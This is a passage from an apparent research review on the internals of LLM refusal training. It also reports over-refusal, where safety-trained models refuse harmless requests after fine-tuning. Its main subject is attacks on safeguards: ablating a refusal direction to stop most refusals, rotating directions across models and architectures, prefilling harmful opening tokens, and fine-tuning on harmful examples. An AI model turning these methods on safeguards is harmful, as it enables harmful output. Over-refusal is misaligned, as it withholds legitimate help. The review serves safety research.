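Many of the features found in the fine-tuned models also worked in the model before fine-tuning. One feature, from a model trained on a false claim about baking, made the original model endorse the claim. Another, from models trained to give harmful advice, made both the original and the fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests. The original Llama model was already a chat model, so its ability to use a refusal feature is unsurprising. The baking example is better evidence that apparently new features build on old ones, although a model can respond to a direction it never normally uses.

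Fine-tuning may well keep old representations while adding new ones. Du and colleagues found this for factual knowledge when they copied activations between base and post-trained models that were judging whether simple statements were true. Copying from the base model to the post-trained one nearly always transferred the fact, but copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained models could still use the base's representations, but had also developed some that the base could not use.

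### Weight changes that act on unsafe inputs

Before this work on features, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training changes a model's weights. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with an object. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The models first learned to carry out every task and then to give a fixed refusal output for unsafe combinations.

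If *W* is a layer's weights before safety training and Δ*W* is the change, the new weights are *W* + Δ*W*. The change was small and specialised, with a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, and the researchers found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models. They also tried weights of the form

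*W* + αΔ*W*,

where α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the safety-trained one. Increasing α pushed the clusters further apart. For the weakest training method, values above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

The weight change from safety training, Δ*W*, mostly produced outputs that the layer's original weights could not have produced, so the training had added something new to individual layers. This is compatible with feature drift, because a layer can learn a new computation that activates a feature the model already has.

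Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs, so Δ*W* had little effect on them. Stronger attacks produced activations that were even closer. If two models inherit from their shared base the representations that make a disguised request look safe, Δ*W* could have little effect on that request in either model. However, the jailbreak results come mainly from the artificial models, for which the researchers designed both the jailbreaks and the language.

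### Refusal training and existing circuits

Safety training may also reuse circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched the Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B base models for small circuits that could produce refusals on their own. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the model's parameters, and removing it stopped nearly all of the base model's refusals. Removing the same number of random components had a much smaller effect on how often harmful requests succeeded.

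The researchers then followed the Llama circuit through safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. Overlap between successive circuits fell from 98% at the beginning to 78% after 20 checkpoints, which suggests that training gradually modified an existing mechanism.

But independent searches at a single checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% and could each produce refusals. The model apparently has many possible refusal circuits, so the search might have switched between them even if the model's usual mechanism did not change. Circuits were also scored on whether they produced refusals to harmful requests, so a circuit that refuses everything would score equally well. These results are therefore better evidence that base models contain components capable of refusal than that safety training develops one particular circuit.

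Changes to a circuit are easier to see in a very small model. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models on short strings of symbols. The examples in the prompt determined whether a model had to copy the first or the last symbol of a new string. Some models were trained on both tasks equally often throughout pretraining, while others started with mostly one task and gradually moved to an equal mix.

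The two training schedules produced different circuits. In models that learned both tasks together, disabling second-layer attention, which moves information between tokens, reduced accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. Models that started mainly with the copy-last task learned largely separate circuits for the two tasks. Disabling second-layer attention in these models reduced accuracy on copy-first to 2% but left copy-last at 99%.

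The researchers next trained the models to refuse one task but still perform the other. Models that used one circuit for both tasks often refused the permitted task too, especially early in training, while models with separate circuits rarely did. To find what caused refusal, the researchers copied the activations of individual components from inputs the model refused into matching inputs it answered. The components that triggered refusal were the ones that had mattered most for the original tasks, so refusal training had repurposed circuits formed in pretraining.

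If large models behave like the two-layer model, models fine-tuned from the same base would tend to refuse some of the same harmless requests, because their refusal training would build on the same circuits. Models from separate pretraining runs could differ in which harmless requests they refuse, even with identical safety data. But some reuse was almost inevitable in a two-layer model, which has few components that refusal training could use, while a large model has many more places to build a separate refusal mechanism.

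## Why refusal training concentrates refusal in few directions

Yu and colleagues found that a base model may contain many circuits that could produce refusals, yet ablating one direction stops most refusals in many chat models. This may be because most refusals in the training examples open with the same few words, so each example pushes the model's activations in nearly the same way. If so, developers who train on similar refusals could produce models with similar weaknesses, even if they start from different bases.

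### Training mostly changes the first few tokens

Chat models use very few phrases to begin their refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma 7B chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

These openings alone can prevent most harmful answers. When the researchers made the Llama 2 base model start its replies with one of five refusal phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed on most requests by teaching them only how to begin one.

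Qi and colleagues tested whether training takes this shortcut by comparing each chat model's next-token predictions with its base model's at every position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, when they were close. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow alignment. Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of one were already in place, and 57.0% of the time when 40 were.

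The training examples may be partly responsible. People who write example refusals don't start them with half of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely generates a reply that starts harmfully and needs correcting.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model trains on a token to which it already gives probability *p*, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. If a base model gives "I" a 2% chance of opening the reply, this factor is 0.98. If it gives "request" a 95% chance after "I cannot fulfil your", the factor is only 0.05. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both have this property, so both should change the start of a refusal most.

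In the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes probabilities near 1, and at 0.5 its bound is too loose to guarantee any concentration. Training would still push on later tokens with about half of the maximum strength on average, so this mechanism probably explains only part of the pattern.

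More recent work still finds shallow alignment after standard training, but shows that other training methods can avoid it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as shallowly aligned, and trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to reply, which spreads the change from training across the assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents training examples in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100.

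A shallowly aligned model can still represent harm deep into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through replies. Activations at these tokens distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly as the replies grew longer. Recognition of harm therefore persists after the opening, but its connection to refusal, which models represent partly separately, weakens.

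### How the first token pushes activations

If refusal training acts mainly on the first token, its effect on activations should depend on which token that is. Labunets worked out this effect for supervised fine-tuning and tested it on OLMo 2 1B Instruct.

A model chooses its next token by comparing the last layer's activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Let *W* be the matrix of these vectors, *p* the list of probabilities the model gives to the tokens, and *e* a list with 1 for the token that opens the example refusal and 0 for all the others. The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening token's probability, and its gradient with respect to the activation is

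*W*(*p* − *e*) = *Wp* − *w*,

where *w* is the vector of the opening token. *Wp* is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Training reduces the loss by moving against the gradient, so it pushes the activation by *w* − *Wp*, towards the opening token and away from the model's current predictions.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: "I" with the vector (1, 0), "Sorry" with (0, 1) and "Sure" with (−1, −1). Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the probability-weighted average of their vectors, *Wp*, is (−0.7, −0.7). Training on a refusal that opens with "I" pushes the activation by (1, 0) − (−0.7, −0.7) = (1.7, 0.7). If the model makes the same predictions for a hundred harmful requests, a hundred refusals that open with "I" all give the same push, whatever the requests are about. A refusal that opens with "Sorry"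 pushes the activation by (0.7, 1.7).

Training adjusts weights, so the activation may not move exactly in the direction of the push. Labunets therefore made a small weight update on one example at a time, recorded how the activations moved, and then restored the weights. In a middle layer, updates on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while updates on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The main axis of movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to the refusal direction across seven sets of prompts.

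These measurements show that training on a single token can move activations along the refusal direction. They are weaker evidence that such training created the direction, because the model had already finished safety training. If the model already used that direction to choose between refusing and answering, new updates might follow it regardless of its origin. Labunets' finding that the direction first appears after supervised fine-tuning is consistent with either origin, since fine-tuning could also have used existing components.

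The calculation also leaves out preference training, although ablation worked best on versions of the model that had received it. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives a similar result for DPO. When the training objective favors one next token over another, the gradient with respect to the last layer's activation always lies along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Many comparisons between a reply that starts with "I" and one that starts with "Sure" would therefore push activations along the same line. This holds exactly only for a single pair of tokens, while real preference data compares whole replies.

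### Counting the directions a set of vectors uses

Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors really uses:

stable rank = total squared length of the vectors / total squared projection onto the one direction that captures the most.

Stable rank equals 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and *k* if they are spread equally over *k* perpendicular directions. Ordinary rank counts every direction, however little the vectors use it. For example, 99 copies of (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1) have an ordinary rank of 2 but a stable rank of 100/99 (about 1.01).

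Labunets applied this measure to the opening tokens of a set of refusals. Let *E* be the matrix whose rows are the lists *e*, one for each refusal. Two refusals with the same opening token have identical rows, and two with different opening tokens have rows at right angles. Each row has length one, so *N* refusals have a total squared length of *N*. The direction that captures the most is the one for the most common opening token, and the amount it captures is the number of refusals that start with that token. Therefore

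stable rank of *E* = *N* / count of the most common opening token = 1 / its frequency.

If 80 of 100 refusals open with the same token, the stable rank is 100/80 = 1.25, even if the other 20 all open differently. If 80 refusals are spread evenly over 16 opening tokens, each token opens five of them and the stable rank is 80/5 = 16. A few unusual refusals therefore barely change the stable rank when one opening dominates the dataset.

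The stable rank of Llama 2 7B Chat's refusals is close to the minimum of 1. Of the replies that Qi and colleagues collected, 96.1% begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Both phrases have the same first token, so the stable rank is at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04.

### Why activations spread less than openings do

Varied openings spread a model's activations much less widely than the formula might suggest. Labunets took the activations of OLMo 2 1B Instruct on 60 harmful prompts and subtracted the average activation on harmless ones. The resulting vectors had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The shifts caused by small training updates on refusals had similar stable ranks.

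One reason is that the push *w* − *Wp* contains more than the opening token. In the three-token example, the lists *e* for "I" and "Sorry" are at right angles, so one refusal of each kind gives a stable rank of 2. But the pushes, (1.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.7), both lead away from "Sure". Their total squared length is 6.76, of which 5.76 lies along the diagonal between them, so their stable rank is 6.76/5.76, or about 1.17. Words with similar uses may also have similar token vectors, which would bring the pushes closer together.

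Labunets observed this limit by pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals that had between one and 16 different opening tokens, without retraining the model. Using more openings raised the stable rank of the gradients, but the rank soon levelled off in the last layer because the model's predictions stayed the same. The gradients were about 2.3 times as spread out in a middle layer as in the last one. Measurements in the last layer, where the formula applies most directly, therefore understate how much variety reaches the layers where researchers usually find refusal directions.

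A model's refusals can also be less varied than the replies in its training data. In another test, Labunets selected prompts whose replies in a safety dataset had increasingly varied openings. The model's own refusals of the same prompts were much less varied.

A component shared by all the vectors also lowers the stable rank. If every harmful prompt moves the activation 3 units in a common direction and 1 unit in a direction of its own, the stable rank is only about 10/9, or 1.1, no matter how many individual directions there are. Part of the low value could therefore come from the subject and wording that the harmful prompts share.

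In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated refusal wording explains the concentration in Llama 2 7B Chat. They calculated gradients for 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 200 harmless prompts paired with the same refusals, and the same harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. The shared wording did not fully account for the concentration, so the harmful prompts must also contribute.

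Their results also suggest that concentrated gradients are not limited to very small models. In three chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, a few directions captured 82% to 89% of the combined gradient from harmful prompts. However, these directions are in weight space, and they do not necessarily correspond to an equally small number of directions in activations.

### Training with more varied refusals

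To test whether varied openings make refusal harder to ablate, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions. Every fine-tuned model was trained on the same questions, but the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, in equal proportions. Ablation can remove more refusals from a model that refuses more often, so Labunets compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions.

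Models trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. The largest drop in the refusal rate from ablation at any point in training was 55 percentage points with eight openings (22 of 40 questions) and 37.5 points with 16 openings (15 of 40).

This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models, because only the refusals in the training data changed. But a difference of seven refusals in one small model tells us little about chat models in general. The questions were also harmless, so the model had to refuse chemistry without the signs of danger normally found in requests that models refuse. And because the model had learned to refuse before the experiment, it might have reused its old mechanism for familiar openings but needed a new one for unfamiliar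 openings. That could produce the same result even if the number of openings itself had no effect.

Labunets also found that the effect of ablation peaked around the time the refusal rate first reached its maximum, then shrank with further training. Released chat models go through far more training and often remain easy to ablate, so a few updates on 40 questions may be a poor model of how their refusals develop.

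Labunets did not test ablating several directions at once. If varied openings only spread refusal over three or four directions, ablating all of them might work as well as ablation did before. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several directions together, and it worked well. Labunets also thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. Other methods of strengthening refusal act on different parts of training.

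### Shared training habits as a rival explanation

The same training habits could give models similar weaknesses even if they share neither a base nor a refusal direction. If most developers train on refusals that open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", each model's refusals could come to depend on a few directions of its own. Researchers could then disable refusal in all of them by ablating one direction in each. If safety training also mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, a jailbreak that makes a compliant opening more likely could work on many of these models.

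Descendants of released chat models may also lose refusals in similar ways because fine-tuning easily changes the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations, a task with no harmful aim, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training raised the rate for their Gemma chat model only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so fine-tuning for a task does not always produce the weakness.

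In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, siblings and same-data pairs learned from identical refusals, so shared habits cannot explain why siblings agreed more than the same-data pairs did.

Agreement between models with the same base fell sharply when their safety data differed. This also happened on two further pretraining datasets, where safety data affected agreement more than the base did. Models with the same base but different safety data correlated at 0.553 and 0.578, while models with different bases but the same safety data correlated at 0.835 and 0.839. On the first dataset, the new safety data also roughly halved the average non-refusal rate, from 0.49 to 0.25.

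This comparison does not isolate the wording of refusals, because the replacement examples also covered different requests. Agreement fell much less on the HarmBench jailbreaks. The two groups' refusal training was also not completely separate, since 4.35% of the examples in their shared preference training overlapped with prompts from the removed safety data.

Similar refusal wording and a shared base could together give two models similar refusal directions, even if the base had no refusal mechanism. The push *w* − *Wp* depends on the token vectors in *W*, which both models inherit from their base. If two developers train the same base on refusals that open with "I", both models start with the same vector for "I" and similar predictions, so training pushes their activations in similar directions. In models with different bases, the same wording would push activations along equally concentrated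 directions, but with different coordinates.

Shared refusal openings could explain why Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction from one post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B worked in a sibling when the base model's direction did not. Researchers could test this by training two pairs of siblings from one base on the same requests. The two models in one pair would learn refusals with the same opening, and those in the other pair would learn refusals with different openings. If the refusal directions were much less alike in the second pair, shared wording would explain part of the similarity. If they were equally alike in both pairs, the cause would more likely be the representations that the siblings inherited or the requests they learned to refuse.

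## Whether a refusal direction carries over between models

A refusal direction calculated in one model works almost as well in another model built on the same base, at least when both learned to refuse from the same data. In a model from another pretraining run, it has no effect until researchers rotate it into that model's coordinates. Further training can change the direction a lot, but some chat models fine-tuned for a task still respond to the direction of the model they came from.

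### The same computation in different coordinates

Two networks can do the same calculation along differently oriented axes. Suppose one pretraining run produces a model whose refusal signal lies along (1, 0). A harmful request gives the activation (3, 4), so the refusal signal is 3. A second run learns the same calculation, but with every activation rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. The same request now gives the activation (−4, 3), and the refusal signal lies along (0, 1) and is again 3.

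The two models would refuse exactly the same requests, yet their refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0. Ablating (1, 0) in the second model turns (−4, 3) into (0, 3) and leaves the refusal signal intact. Rotating (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), and ablating this direction instead turns (−4, 3) into (−4, 0), which has no refusal signal.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. If *x* is an activation, *W* the weights that read it and *R* a rotation, then

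(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rx*) = *Wx*,

because *R*ᵀ undoes *R*. A model with rotated activations and matching weights therefore gives the same output. Some parts of real networks treat each coordinate separately, so the equivalence is not exact, but separate runs have little reason to settle on the same orientation. Models built on one base all start with the orientation of that base.

Fine-tuning seems to preserve most of this orientation. When Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four different tasks, activations before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.96. This is good evidence that the models share coordinates, but weak evidence that the refusal direction is unchanged, because a large component can hide changes in a small one. For example, an activation that moves from (100, 5) to (100, −5) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original, even though its second component has reversed.

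### Swapping directions between models

Chang and colleagues tested whether refusal directions carry over between twelve of their models, four siblings from each of three pretraining runs on the same data. They calculated a refusal direction in each model and ablated it there, then tried ablating directions from other models. They measured non-refusal rates on harmful requests without jailbreaks. Ablating a model's own direction raised its non-refusal rate from 22–30% to 80–98%.

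They expressed the effect of a borrowed direction as a fraction of that rise:

relative effect = (rate with borrowed direction ablated − original rate) / (rate with own direction ablated − original rate).

In one model, for example, ablating its own direction raised the rate from 23.4% to 95.4%. A rotated direction from another run had a relative effect of 0.787, so it raised the rate to about 80%.

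| Direction ablated | Mean relative effect | Range over the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| A sibling's, unrotated | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| Another run's, unrotated | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| Another run's, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| Another run's, with a mismatched rotation | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

The researchers gave two models the same instructions and chose the rotation that best matched one model's activations to the other's. For the mismatched version, they paired activations from different instructions. That version failed, which shows that an arbitrary rotation is not enough.

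The angles between directions are consistent with this. At one layer and token position, siblings' refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, while those from different runs averaged −0.021 and never exceeded 0.046 in absolute value. Two unrelated directions in a 2,000-dimensional space typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so without rotation the directions from separate runs look unrelated.

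A sibling's refusal direction could work unrotated only because the siblings had kept their base's coordinates and post-training had given them nearly the same refusal direction in those coordinates. Most models built on one base are likely to keep its coordinates. It is less certain that their refusal directions will also match, because all twelve models learned from the same safety data, and similar refusal openings alone could align siblings' directions.

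Shared coordinates alone cannot explain shared jailbreaks, because a jailbreak is text, which each model converts into its own coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, a prompt that changes the first model's activation to (1, 4) changes the second model's to (−4, 1), so the refusal signal falls to 1 in both. If separate runs differed only by a rotation, the same jailbreaks would work on all of them. Same-data pairs agree much less than siblings do, so the runs must also differ in how they process prompts.

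### Why a rotated direction may not be the model's own

In 11 of the 12 models, the rotated direction had at least half the effect of the model's own direction and clearly outperformed the mismatched rotation. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry a direction from one run to another. They do not claim that the result is the direction the second model itself uses, or that separate runs learn one refusal mechanism in different coordinates.

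One reason is that the effect did not increase with similarity. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the closest refusal direction found in that model had relative effects of 0.90 to 1.20. In three others, directions with a similarity above 0.9 had relative effects of only 0.59 to 0.79. A ceiling could explain the high effects, since a model that already complies with nearly everything cannot comply much more, but it cannot explain why directions that closely resembled a model's own worked less well.

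The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues describe could also explain the high effects. If many directions can disable refusal, a rotation only has to map the borrowed direction onto one of them. Success then shows that the borrowed direction affects something refusal depends on, but not that the two models normally use matching directions.

The way researchers fit the rotation also makes some success likely. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be two models' activations for the same prompt at corresponding places in the network. If a rotation matched them perfectly, so that *Raᵢ* = *bᵢ* for every prompt, then

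*R*(harmful mean of *a* − harmless mean of *a*) = harmful mean of *b* − harmless mean of *b*.

A linear map that matched the two models' activations would automatically carry one model's difference of means onto the other's. The more informative finding is that a rotation, which cannot stretch or reshape a space, matches the models well enough for this to work. Two models could still pass the test if they arranged harmful and harmless requests in similar ways but used that information differently.

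Formatting tokens may also have contributed to the match. About half of the activations used to fit the rotations came from tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which are the same in every prompt. When the researchers left these tokens out, the similarity between the rotated direction and the model's own fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 for models built on one of the three bases. The match for that base may therefore depend on how the models handle chat formatting. The researchers also measured the refusal directions at formatting tokens.

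A second way of fitting the rotation, which first put every coordinate on the same scale, also succeeded in 11 of 12 models but failed on a different model than the first method did. The overall result is therefore fairly robust, though the result for any one pair of models depends on how researchers align them.

### Transfer between architectures

Rotation can also map refusal directions between models with different architectures. Models such as Llama use attention, whereas state-space models carry information from token to token in a running internal state. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared both kinds, along with a recurrent model and a hybrid, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*.

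Ablating a refusal direction rotated from Llama 3.1 8B into Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, raised Falcon-Mamba's share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 10.5% to 44.0%. Ablating Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised the share to 41.5%. With a random direction put through the same rotation, the share was 9.0%.

The evidence for the other architectures is more mixed. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the rotated direction raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but a random direction also raised it to 32.3%. In Zamba2, a hybrid, the result depended on where the researchers ablated the direction. The share rose from 8.9% to 93.3% when they ablated it at one kind of component, but only to 16.7% at another.

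The models' representations of harm also matched in some detail. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts from a transformer's activations, then used a rotation to apply it to Falcon-Mamba's activations. On the hardest category of harm, which they had kept out of training, the rotated classifier ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% of the time. A classifier trained on Falcon-Mamba did so 78% of the time. When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the rotated classifier ranked ordinary test prompts correctly only 33% of the time, which is below chance.

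Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that different architectures share one representation of refusal. Their results support a shared representation of harm more strongly than an identical refusal mechanism. When they mapped Falcon-Mamba's direction into Llama with a more flexible mapping than a rotation, ablating it raised unsafe answers to 79.0%, compared with 50.5% for Llama's own direction, so the mapped direction is evidently not just a copy of Llama's.

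These models come from different developers and have no common ancestor, so anything they share must come from something else, such as similar text or safety training. Successful transfer after a rotation is therefore not evidence of inheritance. Transfer without a rotation is much better evidence, because it requires both models to use the same coordinates, which separately pretrained models normally don't.

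### Siblings trained with different objectives

Models built on the same base develop different refusal directions when they are trained by different methods. Nguyen and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, preference training and training with reasoning about safety on Llama, Gemma and Qwen bases. In all three families, the refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from one another. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and preference training stayed closer to each other than either did to the direction from training with reasoning.

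How far the directions separated depended on the base and the layer. In Gemma, all three became partly similar again in the middle layers. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and preference training then separated slowly, as their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, only these two became similar again, and in Llama the return to similarity was weakest. Recalculating a model's direction from resampled prompts usually gave a similarity above 0.9, so noise explains little of the separation. Qwen's directions were less stable, however, in its early and middle layers.

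Refusal directions with a similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 are less alike than those of siblings that differ only in the order of their examples (0.947), but far more alike than directions from separate runs. Different objectives thus seem to shift the refusal direction within coordinates the siblings share. The researchers compared angles, so their result does not show how well one sibling's direction would work in another. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, however, one Llama sibling's direction stopped most of the other's refusals.

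Models built on the same base can have similar refusal directions and still differ greatly in how often jailbreaks succeed. On 2,000 adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time on the Gemma model with supervised fine-tuning and 3.4% of the time on the one with preference training. The angle between the two models' refusal directions gives little indication of this difference. The strength of the refusal signal and the prompts that activate it may matter more.

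The unusual direction from training with reasoning has more than one possible cause. The Gemma and Qwen models trained this way write out their reasoning before answering, so at the end of the prompt they may not yet have determined whether to refuse. A direction measured at that point could reflect preparation for reasoning rather than a different way of refusing. The training data also differed somewhat, because preference training needs pairs of good and bad replies and used fewer prompts.

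### Drift during task fine-tuning

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied how task fine-tuning affects a chat model's refusal direction. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B chat models on reasoning problems and general conversation, recalculated the direction during training, and compared it with the original.

The refusal direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first of ten passes through the data. Drift generally increased with depth in the two Llama models, but in Qwen it was greatest in the middle layers, though still strong near the output.

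Safety fell as well. Attack success, averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Every reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, so these rates may exaggerate the harm. But a separate harmfulness rating also rose, from 1.2 to 3.3 on a five-point scale in Llama 2.

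Drift and harm could both be side effects of training, so the researchers tried to reduce the drift. They added a penalty to the training objective that grew whenever an activation's projection onto the original refusal direction changed:

penalty = sum of |current projection − original projection|,

taken over the layers and the tokens of the training replies. This reduced the drift and lowered attack success from 61% to 29% in Llama 2 and from 69% to 36% in Qwen2, but only from 71% to 63% in Llama 3. Applying a stronger penalty early in training and then removing it worked better, with attack success of 20%, 34% and 38% respectively. The models still improved on the reasoning problems by about as much as before.

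This is evidence that drift contributes to the loss of refusal. A comparison that penalised movement along an unrelated direction would strengthen the evidence, because any penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point might protect refusal.

Drift can also accompany better safety. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models on code generation, summaries in German and science questions, one after another. Without protection, both models complied with more harmful requests after training than before, in all six task orders. Much of the variation depended on which task came last.

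The researchers then mixed 500 safety-related prompts into each task's training data. They compared training the model on suitable refusals and helpful answers to these prompts with training it to match the original model's next-token scores. In Mistral, training on the example replies brought attack success to an average of 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but raised refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous by 53.4 points. Matching the scores lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised these mistaken refusals by 5.1 points.

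Mistral's refusal direction stayed closer to the original when the researchers matched the scores. The method that moved the direction further made the model refuse more. After training on example replies, Llama kept most of its refusals even when the researchers ablated its own recalculated direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the original direction is not a reliable sign of safety.

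The two studies are compatible, because an angle measures how far a direction has moved, not whether refusal has become stronger or weaker. Training on reasoning problems did not reinforce refusal, while training on example refusals made the models refuse more, perhaps partly through new mechanisms.

The way the refusal direction was measured may explain some of the Llama result. The researchers always calculated it at the same layer and token position, even if another had become more important. They also used harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones as their comparison set. If a model learns to refuse those too, subtracting their average activation removes part of the refusal signal, and ablating the resulting direction will have less effect.

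Training on harmful examples damages the refusal direction more quickly. *RefusalGuard* found that after training on only ten such examples, the refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had moved away from their original positions and activations extended less far along them. In similar experiments, Lee and colleagues found that the weight changes lay 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. A random direction captures very little of such a change, so most of it was still in other directions. The training in these experiments was meant to remove refusal, and ordinary task training may have different effects.

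### Putting the parent's direction back

If a fine-tuned chat model can still use its parent's refusal direction, strengthening that direction should restore some of its refusals. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, using five public models that other developers had fine-tuned from the Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B chat models for medicine, law or finance.

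The layer where researchers found the most effective refusal direction often changed after fine-tuning. In the medical version of Llama 2 it was layer 13, while in the parent it was layer 14. The researchers therefore tried strengthening the parent's direction at both the parent's layer and the new one, and did the same with the fine-tuned model's own direction. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the medical model. In the two middle columns, the attacker changed how the model chose its next tokens, and in the last, the attacker added text found by an automated search.

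| Direction strengthened | Layer | Plain requests | Changed token choice, chat format | Changed token choice, no chat format | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
| Parent's | Fine-tuned model's | 0.0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| Parent's | Parent's | 1.0 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 20 |
| Own | Fine-tuned model's | 0.0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 25 |
| Own | Parent's | 1.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 27 |

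The parent's direction worked better at the fine-tuned model's layer than at the parent's. Most of the advantage comes from the last column, where attack success was 4% instead of 20%, and the other differences are small. On one measure, the changed token choice with the chat format, strengthening a direction made the model slightly less safe than leaving it unchanged.

To explain why the parent's direction worked best, Chhabra and colleagues measured how much layer 13 added along each direction when the model read harmful prompts. Fine-tuning had reduced the contribution along both the parent's direction and the model's own by about a quarter. Almost all of this reduction came from earlier layers sending layer 13 a weaker signal rather than from changes to its weights, so this part of the refusal mechanism had survived. Strengthening the parent's direction had the advantage of acting more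 selectively on harmful prompts just before the reply.

A more selective version of the method made at least some attacks less successful on all five models. The success rate of attacks using added text fell from 36% to 0% in the medical Gemma model and from 66% to 1% in the finance Gemma model, but only from 62% to 47% in the finance version of Llama 2. Mistaken refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the models were not just refusing everything. The researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each model, so the method may be less dependable on a new model than it was on these five.

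These results show that task fine-tuning can leave the parent's direction usable, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning moves refusal to another layer. Researchers select one direction from many candidates that may work almost equally well, so a small change in the model can alter which one they select. Chang and colleagues built sibling models on one base that differed only in the order of their training examples, yet the selected layer ranged from 9 to 11 and the token position also varied. A move from layer 14 to layer 13 could easily arise in the same way. The move from layer 31 to layer 21 in the medical Gemma model is harder to explain this way.

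## How much of the shared vulnerability passes through the refusal direction

Models from different pretraining runs fail on partly different jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues found that giving one model another's refusal signal on each prompt removes about half of that difference, leaving the other half unexplained. Work on particular jailbreaks suggests that some weaken refusal directly, some hide the harm in a request, and some do both.

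A shared refusal direction may not be the reason that models built on one base have similar vulnerability profiles, because they also inherit much else from that base. Swapping and ablating directions cannot establish whether it is the reason. Ablation stops a model from refusing most harmful requests, whereas a vulnerability profile shows which prompts succeed more often than others.

### Comparing two models on the same prompt

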